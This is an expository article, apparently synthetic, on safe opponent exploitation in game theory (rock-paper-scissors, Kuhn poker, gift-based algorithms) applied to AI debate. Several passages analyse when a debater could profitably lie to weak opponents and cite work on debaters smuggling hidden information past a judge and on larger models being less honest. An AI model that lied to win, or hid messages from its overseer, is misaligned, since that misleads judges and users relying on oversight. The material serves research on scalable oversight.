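# Safe opponent exploitation and lying against weak opponents in AI debate

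## How a debate game is scored and why the opponent's skill matters

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a human or a weaker model. The debater that convinces the judge earns the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system.

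Debate relies on competition between the debaters. A debater that makes a false claim gives its opponent something to attack, so the truth should be easier to defend. This assumes the opponent can find the false claim and show the judge what is wrong with it.

### The rules of the game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
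3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. Each debater aims to maximise its own probability of winning. One debater's win is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to pick the debater "who said the most useful true thing" as the winner. They propose training the debaters by self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself. After training, a user can take the answer from step 2 and skip the argument.

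"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters chose to contest, not a full list of the arguments for each place.

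The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call this claim empirical, meaning that it may hold for some judges and questions but not others. They hope that, if it holds, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only their own strategy.

A counting problem from the same work shows how refutation is supposed to go. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some large number, a count that would take the judge far too long to check. She must also state the count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts is false, and Bob names the half he disputes. They repeat this with the disputed half until a single number remains, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. If Bob always picks a false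 count, a false total always loses, so Alice's best opening is the true count.

Now suppose Bob is less skilled. If he ever picks a half for which Alice gave the right count, she can tell the truth from then on and win, even though her total was false. Narrowing a range of about a million numbers to one takes twenty halvings. If Alice keeps one half correct at every split, a Bob who chose by coin toss would reach the false entry about once in a million debates. Her lie would therefore nearly always work against him, although under the same rules and judge it would never work against a Bob who always picked the half with the false count.

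Irving and colleagues were aware of this dependence. Because no practical system plays optimally, they consider play that is close to optimal. They hope that debaters at that level will sometimes miss arguments but won't try to mislead, and they admit that this hope is far from a solid argument. They also ask for debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger one may be able to tell lies that the other cannot refute. Self-play makes the debaters equally strong by using the same model on both sides, but that model may still be unable to refute some of the lies it can tell. A debater may also face other models or earlier versions of itself.

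### Value, best response and exploitability

Game theory has exact terms for what a player can guarantee itself and what it can gain from an opponent's mistakes. Rock-paper-scissors is enough to define both, with a win scoring 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

A strategy may be mixed, meaning that the player picks moves at random with fixed probabilities. The expected payoff of strategy s against an opponent's strategy t is u(s, t), and the worst case of s is the lowest u(s, t) over all t. The value of the game, v, is the highest worst case that any strategy can achieve, and a strategy that achieves it is called minimax. In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax strategy plays each move with probability one third, and v is 0. This strategy draws on average against any opponent, because every move the opponent can make wins, loses and ties against it equally often.

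A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In two-player zero-sum games, the strategies that occur in equilibria are exactly the minimax strategies. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) explains that they are also interchangeable, meaning that a player's strategy from one equilibrium and the opponent's strategy from another also form an equilibrium. A player who wants only the value of the game therefore doesn't need to guess which equilibrium its opponent has in mind.

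A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a particular opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, the best response is to always play paper, which wins every round. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, measure the risk of a strategy by its exploitability, which is the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who switches to scissors wins every round. A player can also take an intermediate approach by favoring paper without always playing it.

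| Strategy | Average per round against constant rock | Worst-case average per round | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half paper, a quarter rock, a quarter scissors | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always paper | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Uniform play gains nothing extra against a player who always chooses rock, however long the match lasts. In *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that equilibrium play is too conservative against opponents of limited rationality, but a best response to an estimate of the opponent's strategy does poorly whenever that estimate is wrong.

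In rock-paper-scissors contests between programs, playing uniformly at random is safe but scores far below the best programs. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, reran the first international contest, with 25 entrants and 1,000 rounds per match. The uniform random player scored −36 over its 24 matches, in effect zero, and came 20th. The winner, Iocaine Powder, scored 4,123. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used 43 programs, some of them weak by design. Uniform play averaged 0.00 per match of 1,000 rounds, and the best program, Greenberg, averaged 288. A player that always chose rock averaged −610 and lost all 1,000 rounds to the opponent it did worst against.

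Greenberg also lost very little to its worst opponent in the set, fewer than 4 points per 1,000 rounds. That figure covers only the opponents in that set, though. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents to beat each program, the average loss across the programs rose from 316 to 420. A low loss against known opponents therefore does not mean low exploitability, which also covers opponents nobody has met yet.

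Language models can be weak opponents in this sense. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested them on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Without a tool for generating random choices, the models played almost the same move every time. A tool helped them carry out a given mixture, but some models declined to use it as their own prize rose. An informed opponent needed relatively few observations to earn more than its equilibrium payoff, and what it learned against one copy of a model could help against other copies with similar prompts. Prompting can reduce this weakness. With the method of *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a language model averaged a score close to zero at rock-paper-scissors against programs built to find patterns in its play. In debate, the corresponding weakness would be regularly failing to challenge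 a certain kind of false claim.

The same terms apply to debate. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a debater who wins half the time averages 0. Speaking first may be an advantage or a disadvantage, so Irving and colleagues propose, as one remedy, holding two debates on each question with the order swapped. This makes the game symmetric, so both debaters can guarantee the same average score. The value of the game must therefore be 0, which corresponds to winning half of all debates.

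### What "safe" promises

A debater might aim never to do worse than the game's value in expectation, to win every debate, or to win as much as possible against its current opponent. These aims are easy to confuse, but they require different strategies.

No strategy can guarantee winning every debate in a symmetric game, since two perfect debaters must split their wins. A strategy that guarantees at least breaking even on average can still lose over a run of games. In rock-paper-scissors, the total score of a player who chooses uniformly at random has a standard deviation of about 26 points over 1,000 rounds, so the player finishes at −26 or worse in roughly one match in six without making a mistake. To win as much as possible against the current opponent, a player has to play a best response to that opponent, which may make the player exploitable.

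In the literature on exploiting opponents, a "safe" strategy is one with a guaranteed minimum expected payoff. McCracken and Bowling call a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff never falls more than ε below the game's value, whatever the opponent does. Jeary and Turrini also describe safety as guaranteeing at least the value in expectation. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) still uses the term this way. It starts from a strategy with a certified worst case and requires every later strategy to keep its worst-case expected payoff within a fixed allowance of the first strategy's. In repeated play, the minimum can apply to the whole series, so the expected total must be at least the value times the number of rounds. A player might then risk in one round what it gained from an opponent's earlier mistakes.

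Under this definition, a debater could play safely and still lie, get caught and lose particular debates, as long as its expected total score stayed above the floor. The floor protects the debater's score, but not a judge who accepts a false answer or a user who acts on it.

Irving and colleagues briefly considered repeated debates. They noted that debaters could use information from past debates, but argued that this does not change optimal play because the game is zero-sum. This is right about the score a debater can guarantee. It leaves open how much more a debater could score after watching an opponent miss the same kind of flaw several times.

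Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater that pursues a second aim while keeping its probability of winning above a set threshold. They show that this is possible in the debate protocol they analyse, because small biases in the reported claims do not affect who wins but can carry information to the judge about a matter outside the question. This threshold is similar to a floor, but it applies only with the other participants' strategies held fixed. A safe strategy has to keep its floor against every opponent, including one who pretends to be weak and then stops.

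### Lies, errors and assigned sides

A debater lies when, in order to win, it gives a statement or answer that it has reason to think is false. An honest mistake is not a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying by language models similarly, as stating something other than what the model believes with the intent that the receiver accept it as true, and treats holding a false belief as inaccuracy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates dishonesty from incompetence in the same way.

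Because it is disputed whether language models have beliefs, Ren and colleagues used a working test. They first gave a model a reason to make a false statement about some fact. They then asked it about the same fact three times in neutral terms, took a consistent answer as its belief, and compared that belief with the earlier statement. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This is evidence against the assumption that a model which knows more will lie less, but it does not show how often a trained debater would lie, because the models date from early 2025 or before and the pressure came from written prompts instead of a reward for winning.

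Distinguishing lies from errors matters because they have different causes. More knowledge would reduce errors, which a debater makes because it doesn't know better. But a debater lies because lying raises its score, so more knowledge may only help it decide when to lie. The definition of lying excludes selective framing of true statements, which Holland and colleagues study, although this can also mislead a judge.

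Debate games also differ in whether debaters pick their own answers. In the original game they do, and Irving and colleagues stress that nobody is forced to lie and that both debaters may defend the same answer. Their experiments restricted this choice. In one, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One side had to be honest, and the other had to commit to a false label at the start. With six pixels revealed, the honest side won 88.9% of the time, whereas the same classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels.

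Assigning debaters to the honest and lying sides shows how often lies win, but not whether or when a debater would choose to lie. The average win rate also doesn't show which lies succeed. In this experiment, the successful lies clustered on a few labels, such as calling a 5 an 8. Both sides used a strong search method with full access to the judge, so these lies succeeded more because of the judge's limits than because of a weak opponent. A debater free to choose could lie only in these cases and be honest about every other digit.

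A debater could likewise choose its strategy to suit its opponent. Suppose it estimates from earlier rounds that its opponent has a low catch rate, meaning the opponent seldom exposes a lie and gets the judge to rule against the liar. Honest play may then be like choosing rock, paper or scissors with equal probability against someone who always plays rock, which is safe but wins less than the opponent would allow. Lying may win more if the estimate is right. Can the debater lie to weak opponents and still keep its guarantee if the estimate is wrong?

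## Theorems on when deviating from equilibrium is safe

Whether a player can deviate from minimax play and keep its guarantee depends on how strict the guarantee is. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who may risk a small fixed amount over a whole match can almost fully exploit an opponent who always plays rock, but one who may risk nothing can never exploit that opponent, however obvious the pattern becomes. Under the stricter guarantee, the player can exploit only an opponent who makes mistakes that lose points even against a minimax strategy. It can then risk the points the opponent has given away.

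### A limited allowance for losses

McCracken and Bowling addressed the problem that a player's model of its opponent can be wrong. Fictitious play, one of the oldest modelling methods, counts how often the opponent has chosen each move and plays a best response to those frequencies. This works against an opponent with fixed habits, but one who knows the method can keep the same count, predict the next move and win every round. McCracken and Bowling argue that better models reduce this problem but don't remove it, because no program can model every possible opponent, including those that are modelling the program in return.

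Their solution leaves the model alone and limits how far the player may act on it. They write SAFE(ε) for the set of all ε-safe strategies, those with a worst-case payoff no more than ε below the value v. SAFE(0) contains only the minimax strategies. A larger ε adds strategies that could lose more but could also win more. In their algorithm, Safe Policy Selection, ε is an allowance that changes from round to round. In each round t the player does the following:

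1. It picks the strategy in SAFE(ε) that its opponent model rates highest.
2. It draws a move from that strategy and plays it.
3. It observes the opponent's move and updates the model.
4. It calculates the next allowance: ε(t+1) = ε(t) + f(t+1) + u(s, a) − v.

In step 4, s is the strategy the player has just used, a is the opponent's actual move, and u(s, a) is the average payoff of s against a. The allowance grows when u(s, a) is above the value and shrinks when it is below. The term f is a small bonus that the player receives every round, and the average bonus must become negligible over a long match. McCracken and Bowling chose f(t) = β/t, where β is the difference between the value and the lowest payoff in the game, and the allowance starts at f(1).

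In rock-paper-scissors v is 0 and β is 1, so the allowance starts at 1 and the player may open with any strategy. Suppose the player plays paper with certainty and the opponent plays scissors. The allowance falls to 1 + 1/2 − 1 = 1/2. The player can still play paper with probability up to two thirds if it splits the rest equally between rock and scissors. If the opponent plays scissors again, the allowance falls to 1/3. If the opponent had opened with rock, the allowance would have risen to 2.5, and the player could have kept playing paper with certainty.

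An opponent who guesses right every time therefore gains 1 point in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. This adds up to about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds and 14.4 over a million, so the player's average loss per round tends to zero. No opponent can do better, because the player never risks more than its current allowance, so the allowance can't become negative. The allowance always equals the sum of the bonuses so far plus the player's net gain or loss relative to the game's value, so the player's total shortfall can't exceed the sum of the bonuses.

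To test the algorithm, McCracken and Bowling attached it to each of the 24 modelling programs from the rock-paper-scissors contest and reran the tournament. Fifteen programs scored significantly more than before, and none scored significantly less. The weakest entrant, Peterbot, rose from −19,674 to 101, while the winner, Iocaine Powder, barely changed, going from 4,123 to 4,116. RussRocker4, which placed mid-table, had lost to the runner-up by 530 points per match and now lost by 6, and its wins over weak programs stayed the same size.

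McCracken and Bowling compare their algorithm, Safe Policy Selection, to insurance. In matches that a program was already winning, it reduced winnings by an average of about 4.5 points over 1,000 rounds. The reduction was far larger for two programs playing against Peterbot, one of which saw its winnings fall from 803 points to 279. They had no proof that a player using the algorithm would do as well as its opponent model could. Hedge, a learning algorithm that shifts probability toward whichever of several strategies has earned more, has such a proof, but in their comparison it significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger programs and left Peterbot at −1,309. One likely reason is that Hedge could only switch between the minimax strategy and the modeller's recommendation, with a permitted shortfall that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, rather than with the logarithm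 as in Safe Policy Selection.

This guarantee requires that a move affect only the current round's payoff. McCracken and Bowling say it no longer holds if moves also change the state of later play. It also reaches the full value only as the number of rounds goes to infinity, which Jeary and Turrini call the method's key theoretical drawback, since real matches end. After 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the guaranteed minimum is −7.5, not 0.

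### Gifts

For a match of T rounds, the strict requirement is that the player's expected total be at least T × v against every possible opponent. Playing a minimax strategy in every round meets this requirement, but it was an open question whether anything else does. Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, had built a program that starts from a precomputed equilibrium strategy, adjusts its opponent model to the actions it observes, and plays a best response to the model. The program had no guaranteed minimum payoff, and Jeary and Turrini report that the paper conjectured that no method could exploit opponents without risking the value of the game.

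Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) disproved their own conjecture in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*. As Jeary and Turrini describe the result, safe exploitation becomes possible when the opponent plays a gift. An opponent's strategy y is a gift if the player has a minimax strategy x to which y is not a best response. Since a best response to x holds the player to exactly v, y is a gift exactly when u(x, y) > v for some minimax x.

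A weak opponent does not necessarily give gifts. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock is maximally exploitable. But uniform play, the only minimax strategy, averages 0 against every move, so always choosing rock is a best response to it and therefore not a gift.

Gifts appear when the opponent has a bad move available. Suppose the opponent, but not the player, can also play a fourth move, the dud, which loses 3 points to rock and draws with paper and scissors. These are the player's payoffs:

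| Player's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Against the dud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The value is still 0, because the opponent can ignore the dud. Playing each move one third of the time is still the only minimax strategy, and it averages 1 point against the dud, so each dud the opponent plays is a gift worth 1 point.

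The dud is a dominated move, meaning that the opponent has another strategy that does at least as well against everything the player might do and better against something. Here that strategy is to mix rock, paper and scissors equally. One might expect all gifts to be dominated moves, which a competent opponent would never play, but the definition is wider. In the following version of matching pennies the opponent has a third option, the gamble:

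| Player's move | Against heads | Against tails | Against the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Tails | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The gamble is not dominated, because if the player chooses tails, it earns the opponent 2 points, more than either of the other moves would. No other move in the game is dominated either, so repeatedly deleting dominated moves would not remove the gamble. Yet the player's minimax strategy, which is to choose heads half the time, earns an average of 0.5 against the gamble, more than the game's value of 0. An opponent who gambles because it expects tails has therefore given a gift, even though gambling would have been its best move if it had guessed right.

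### When a safe deviation exists

Under the resulting theorem, a player with at least one non-minimax strategy can safely deviate from minimax play if and only if the opponent has a gift available. Both directions have short proofs.

Suppose a gift exists. If a mixed strategy is a gift, at least one of its moves is too, so let a be a single move against which a minimax strategy x earns v + g, where g > 0. The player uses x in every round, except that if the opponent plays a in the first round, the player may use a strategy with exploitability of up to g in the second. This deviation can lose at most g relative to v, and it happens only after the player has gained g above v in the first round. The player can therefore depart from minimax play without its expected total falling below T × v.

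Now suppose the opponent has no gift, so every move it can make gives the player exactly v whichever minimax strategy the player uses. Consider any plan that departs from minimax play, and the first round in which it can do so. Before that round the player has no surplus, whatever the opponent did. An opponent who knows the plan can make the moves that lead to the departure, play a best response to it, and use its own minimax strategy in every later round. The best response gives the player less than v, and the opponent's minimax play prevents the player from recovering the loss. The player's expected total is below T × v, so the plan is not safe.

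In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the only safe strategy is to play uniformly at random for the whole match. Even if the opponent has played rock 999 times in a row, a player who insists on safety must still choose at random in the last round. A debater who has found a weak opponent may likewise have no safe way to exploit it.

This result requires the accepted expected loss to be exactly zero. Suppose the player instead accepts an expected loss of at most 0.01 points over the entire match. It can start with an allowance of 0.01 and use McCracken and Bowling's update rule without further bonuses. In the first round it plays paper with an extra probability of 1% and otherwise chooses uniformly. If the opponent plays rock, the player gains 0.01 on average, and its allowance doubles to 0.02. It risks the whole allowance each round, and after seven rocks the allowance is 1.28, enough to play paper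 with certainty. The player expects to win about 994 points in 1,000 rounds against constant rock and to lose at most 0.01 against any other opponent.

Doubling at every step works only while the opponent keeps playing rock. Against a less regular opponent, the player should risk only part of the allowance, because one wrong prediction could otherwise use it up. Still, the example suggests that whether a game has gifts matters less in practice than the theorem implies, since a player willing to accept a tiny expected loss to learn about the opponent can often start exploiting without a gift.

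Later work has explored such relaxations. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) presents an algorithm that sits between minimax play and no-regret learning. No-regret learning aims to do about as well as the best fixed strategy would have done. The algorithm covers the harder case in which the player sees only its own payoff after each round. The proof requires a minimax strategy that gives every move some probability, and the paper also proves that no algorithm could do much better. Wang et al. (2011), in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, relax the guarantee differently, requiring the expected payoff to be above the minimax payoff with high probability rather than with certainty. They used their method on a table-tennis robot, which learned a player's habits to choose a forehand, backhand or middle position before the serve.

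### Why luck must not count

A player who wants to use gifts has to keep track of them. Counting the points it has won and risking that amount is unsafe, even in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where there are no gifts.

Suppose a player chooses at random in the first round. If it wins a point, which happens one time in three, it risks that point by playing paper in the second round. An opponent who foresees this plays scissors and takes the point back. If the player drew or lost the first round, it chooses at random again and breaks even on average. Its expected score over the two rounds is 0 + 1/3 × (−1) = −1/3, which is below the game's value of 0.

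The point from the first round was luck. Across many matches, equally many losses cancel out such wins. A player that gives back its lucky wins but keeps its unlucky losses therefore ends up behind. If it continues like this for 1,000 rounds against an opponent who always foresees the paper, it loses about 20 points on average. Chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 26 points, so the player could easily miss this loss in any one match.

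The safe method counts expected winnings. Let k be the accumulated gifts, starting at k(1) = 0. After each round the player updates the total by

k(t+1) = k(t) + u(s, a) − v,

where s is again the mixed strategy that the player used and a is the opponent's move. The player does not enter the result of the round. It enters what its strategy would have earned on average against that move, which leaves out the luck of its own draw. In the next round it may use any strategy with exploitability of at most k, and it picks the one that does best against its opponent model. This is Safe Policy Selection with the bonus f removed. Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithm of this kind has the abbreviation RWYWE, for "risk what you've won in expectation".

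The game with the dud shows how the two ways of counting differ. Suppose the player believes, from earlier matches, that its opponent favors rock:

| Round | k before the round | Player's strategy | Opponent's move | Expected payoff | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | One third each (draws paper) | Dud | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | Always paper | Rock | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | Always paper | Scissors | −1 | −1 |
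| 4 | 1 | Always paper | Scissors | −1 | −1 |

In the first round the player happened to draw paper and won nothing from the dud. It still gains an allowance of 1, because its strategy would have won 1 point on average. The allowance would also have been 1 if the player had drawn rock and won 3 points. After the fourth round k is back at 0, and the player has to return to uniform play until the next gift. The expected payoffs sum to 0, as the guarantee requires, but the actual score is −1 because the player was unlucky in the first round and then risked a gift that had earned it no points.

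In round 2 the player added to its allowance without receiving another dud. Playing paper against rock earns more than the value of the game, so a correct prediction increases k just as a gift does. The player needs a dud to start exploiting, but correct predictions can then increase k enough to allow more exploitation. In principle, one dud could be enough for the player to keep exploiting for the rest of the match.

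If the player's strategy in a round has exploitability of at most k, the player can fall at most k below the value v in that round, so k never becomes negative. After T rounds, k equals the sum of the u(s, a) terms minus T × v, so that sum is at least T × v. The player's expected score equals the expected value of the sum, so it is also at least T × v, which proves safety. This holds even if the opponent knows the algorithm, the opponent model and everything that has happened so far, as long as it chooses its move before learning which move the player has drawn.

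An opponent can therefore pretend to be weak, but it loses value while it does so. If it plays duds to lure the player into playing paper and then switches to scissors, it can win back at most what it lost on the duds, plus whatever the player has since gained from correct predictions.

### Choosing a minimax strategy and spending gifts

A player can also gain from a weak opponent without risking any gifts if the game has several minimax strategies. Each of them guarantees the value of the game, but some may earn more than others against an opponent who makes mistakes. Suppose the player can choose left or right and the opponent has three moves. The first move always gives the player 0 points. The second gives the player 2 points if it chose left and 0 otherwise, and the third gives it 2 points if it chose right and 0 otherwise. The value of this game is 0, and left, right and every mixture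 of them are minimax. A player who expects the opponent's second move should choose left, because it still gets at least 0 if the prediction is wrong.

Equilibrium strategies in zero-sum games are interchangeable, and *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) applies this to games between an attacker and a defender. The defender can safely use any of its own equilibrium strategies. But it would be dangerous to calculate one of the attacker's equilibrium strategies and defend only against that, because the attacker may have many others that are equally good.

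A player can choose among minimax strategies from the first round, before the opponent has made any mistakes, but this limits the player to strategies that guarantee the value of the game. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has only one such strategy, so the player can gain nothing this way. Using accumulated gifts allows any other strategy, but only after the opponent's mistakes have given the player enough to cover that strategy's possible loss. The choice of minimax strategy also affects how quickly gifts build up. In the example above, the opponent's second move adds 2 to k if the player chose left and nothing if the player chose right.

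Ganzfried and Sandholm's other algorithms combine both sources of gain. In BEFEWP, or "best equilibrium and full exploitation when possible", the player computes a best response to its opponent model and plays it if k is at least that response's exploitability. Otherwise, it plays the minimax strategy that does best against the model. In BEFFE, or "best equilibrium followed by full exploitation", the player waits longer, playing the best minimax strategy until k is large enough to allow full exploitation in all the remaining rounds. It then exploits until the end.

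Suppose the full best response has an exploitability of 1, k is 0.5, and ten rounds remain. A player using RWYWE would risk the 0.5 immediately by shifting only partway toward the best response. With BEFEWP, the player would wait until k reached 1 before playing the best response. With BEFFE, the player would need a k of 10 now, and 1 less after each round.

All three approaches are safe, so the choice between them depends on how much they are likely to win. Waiting lets the player improve its opponent model before risking any gifts on it, and gifts spent on a wrong model are lost. But gifts left unspent when the match ends earn the player nothing extra. Jeary and Turrini expect a sudden switch to full exploitation to do well because the opponent can't predict when it will come. That seems right if the opponent doesn't know the algorithm. An opponent who does know it can track k as well as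 the player can, so it could play scissors as soon as the switch comes, though it still can't push the player's expected total below the floor.

### Hidden information

In poker and many other games, a player can't observe enough to calculate the opponent's gifts. It sees what the opponent did with one hand, but not what the opponent would have done with others. The term u(s, a) is then undefined, because it depends on the opponent's strategy for every possible hand.

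Jeary and Turrini give a version of the update for games in which the players reveal their cards at the end of each round. The player constructs an imaginary opponent that acts as the real one did with the cards it held, and otherwise plays as well as possible against the player's strategy. The player then adds to k only the amount above the game's value that its strategy would have earned against this imaginary opponent. Any real opponent consistent with the observation would have given the player at least as much, so the player never credits itself with more than it received, and the safety argument still holds.

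As a result, the player misses many gifts. Suppose an opponent is equally likely to receive a strong or a weak hand, and folding a strong hand loses it 2 points compared with its best play. The opponent always folds, which is correct only for the weak hand, so it gives the player 2 × 1/2 = 1 point per round on average. When the player sees a folded strong hand, it adds 1 to k. When it sees a folded weak hand, it has to assume that the opponent would have played a strong one correctly, so it adds nothing. On average, the player credits itself with half a point per round, which is half of what the opponent gives away.

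If the opponent can fold without showing its cards, the player also has to assume the worst about those cards. Since every fold could have come from a weak hand, the player adds nothing to k, even if the opponent keeps folding strong hands. A correct opponent would fold only half the time, so frequent folds might make the player suspect a mistake. But any run of folds could also result from bad cards, so increasing k on suspicion would risk the guarantee.

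*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* offers another way to handle hidden cards, a fixed allowance for how far the player's worst case may fall in each round. The allowance doesn't depend on earlier gifts, so the player needs no record of them, and it also covers the strategies the player uses to probe the opponent for information. The permitted strategies form a polytope, so the player can find the best one for its model of the opponent by linear programming. A wrong model can't lower the worst case by more than the allowance, but the allowance applies again in every round. With an allowance of 0.01 per round, the floor after 1,000 rounds is 10 points below what the starting strategy guarantees, whereas relying on accumulated gifts would keep the floor at the value of the game.

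Nobody can calculate exact minimax strategies for large games. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, according to Jeary and Turrini, so programs solve a simplified version and translate the result back. The resulting strategy only approximates an equilibrium and is somewhat exploitable. Programs therefore cannot find a SAFE(0) strategy or choose the best minimax strategy.

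Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the player's starting strategy, and call the result prime-safety. The player counts anything it expects to earn above this lower amount as a gift. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* similarly argues that the traditional requirement is too strict when computational limits mean that even players who don't try to exploit anyone can be exploited.

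A lower floor lets the player take more risks, but it also changes what counts as a gift. Suppose a player's starting strategy in ordinary rock-paper-scissors is to play paper half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time, which has a worst case of −0.25. Against an opponent who plays perfectly, choosing each move one third of the time, this strategy averages 0, so the player adds 0.25 to k in an average round although the opponent has made no mistake. Always playing paper has a worst case of −1, which is 0.75 below the floor, so after about three rounds k is large enough to allow it. Over 1,000 rounds, the player is guaranteed a total of only −250, the same as with the starting strategy, whereas an exact minimax strategy would guarantee 0.

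## Experiments on safe exploitation in poker and other small games

Researchers have tested safe exploitation mostly in simplified poker, where a computer can calculate the value of the game and the worst-case result of any strategy. In these tests, safe exploiters won far more than equilibrium players against opponents who made large mistakes, but only a little more against those who played close to equilibrium.

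### Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker has two players and three cards, and each player puts in one chip and receives one card. The first player can check or bet another chip, and after a check the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet must call or fold, and if nobody folds, the higher card wins. The game's value for the first player is −1/18, an average loss of about 0.056 chips per hand, because the second player acts with more information.

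Ganzfried and Sandholm tested their gift-based algorithms on Kuhn poker against four types of opponents, which Jeary and Turrini later reused:

- The random opponent chooses every action with equal probability.
- The sophisticated opponent stays within 0.2 of an equilibrium strategy at each decision.
- The dynamic opponent plays randomly for 100 hands and then plays a best response for the other 900.
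- The equilibrium opponent plays a very close approximation of an equilibrium.

Jeary and Turrini used two larger versions of the game, one with six cards and one with four bet sizes. Their player always acted first, saw the opponent's card after each hand, and played 1,000 hands against each opponent. They repeated every match 40,000 times. These are the average payoffs per hand with four bet sizes, for a player that started from a nearly exact equilibrium strategy:

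| Player | Random | Sophisticated | Dynamic | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy throughout | 0.239 | −0.027 | −0.018 | −0.056 |
| Adapted BEFFE (saves gifts for the end) | 0.321 | −0.027 | −0.029 | −0.056 |
| Adapted BEFEWP (waits until it can afford a full best response) | 0.445 | −0.018 | −0.007 | −0.055 |
| Adapted RWYWE (risks gifts at once) | 0.583 | −0.010 | 0.002 | −0.056 |

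The random opponent gives many gifts because it folds even its best card half the time when facing a bet. Risking these gifts at once more than doubled the player's winnings, from 239 to 583 chips per 1,000 hands. Against the sophisticated opponent, the same algorithm gained only 17 chips per 1,000 hands over equilibrium play, and in the six-card game it gained fewer than 2.

The dynamic opponent is used to test whether pretending to be weak helps a player. It didn't help against the adapted RWYWE, which finished ahead of equilibrium play. The adapted BEFFE did worse than equilibrium play, though it stayed well above the floor of −0.056. The original BEFFE had the same weakness in Ganzfried and Sandholm's tests. BEFFE probably saves its gifts for too long, and the opponent has stopped making the mistakes in BEFFE's model by the time BEFFE tries to exploit them.

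Jeary and Turrini also tested prime-safety, which protects only the worst-case value of the player's own starting strategy. They solved smaller versions of each game, with fewer cards or bet sizes, and used the resulting strategies in the full game. In the six-card game, a strategy from the three-card game had a worst-case value of −0.098, compared with −0.061 for the nearly exact strategy. With the adapted RWYWE, the player with the worse starting strategy won 0.481 per hand against the random opponent, compared with 0.270 for the player with the better one, because its lower worst-case value allowed it to take larger risks. Against the dynamic opponent, it lost 0.047 per hand, compared with 0.035 for the player with the better strategy.

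Even without exploitation, a strategy with a better worst case sometimes won less. The strategy from the four-card game was slightly more exploitable than the one from the five-card game, but won more against the random opponent (0.079 compared with 0.050). Davis (2015) notes that exploitability often predicts head-to-head results poorly, because it doesn't measure how likely an opponent is to find the worst case.

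### Restricted Nash response

A player that accepts a small expected loss can start exploiting without gifts, and it will want the strategy that gains the most for a given risk. In 2007, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling introduced restricted Nash response, a method for finding such strategies. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the player constructs a modified game in which the opponent must follow the player's model of it with probability p and can otherwise play freely. The player then computes an equilibrium of this game and uses its own equilibrium strategy in the real game. At p = 0 this gives a minimax strategy, and at p = 1 a best response to the model. For values of p in between, no strategy with the same exploitability earns more against the modelled opponent.

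Rock-paper-scissors shows how this works. If the model predicts constant rock, the player's strategy changes at two values of p:

| p | Strategy | Average against constant rock | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | One third each | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Two thirds paper, one third rock | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | −1 |

The middle strategy earns two thirds of the maximum gain at one third of the maximum risk. It never plays scissors, which would lose to rock, but plays rock often enough to limit its losses if the opponent switches to scissors. A simpler compromise is to play paper one third of the time and otherwise choose uniformly among all three moves. This has the same worst case but earns only 1/3 against constant rock.

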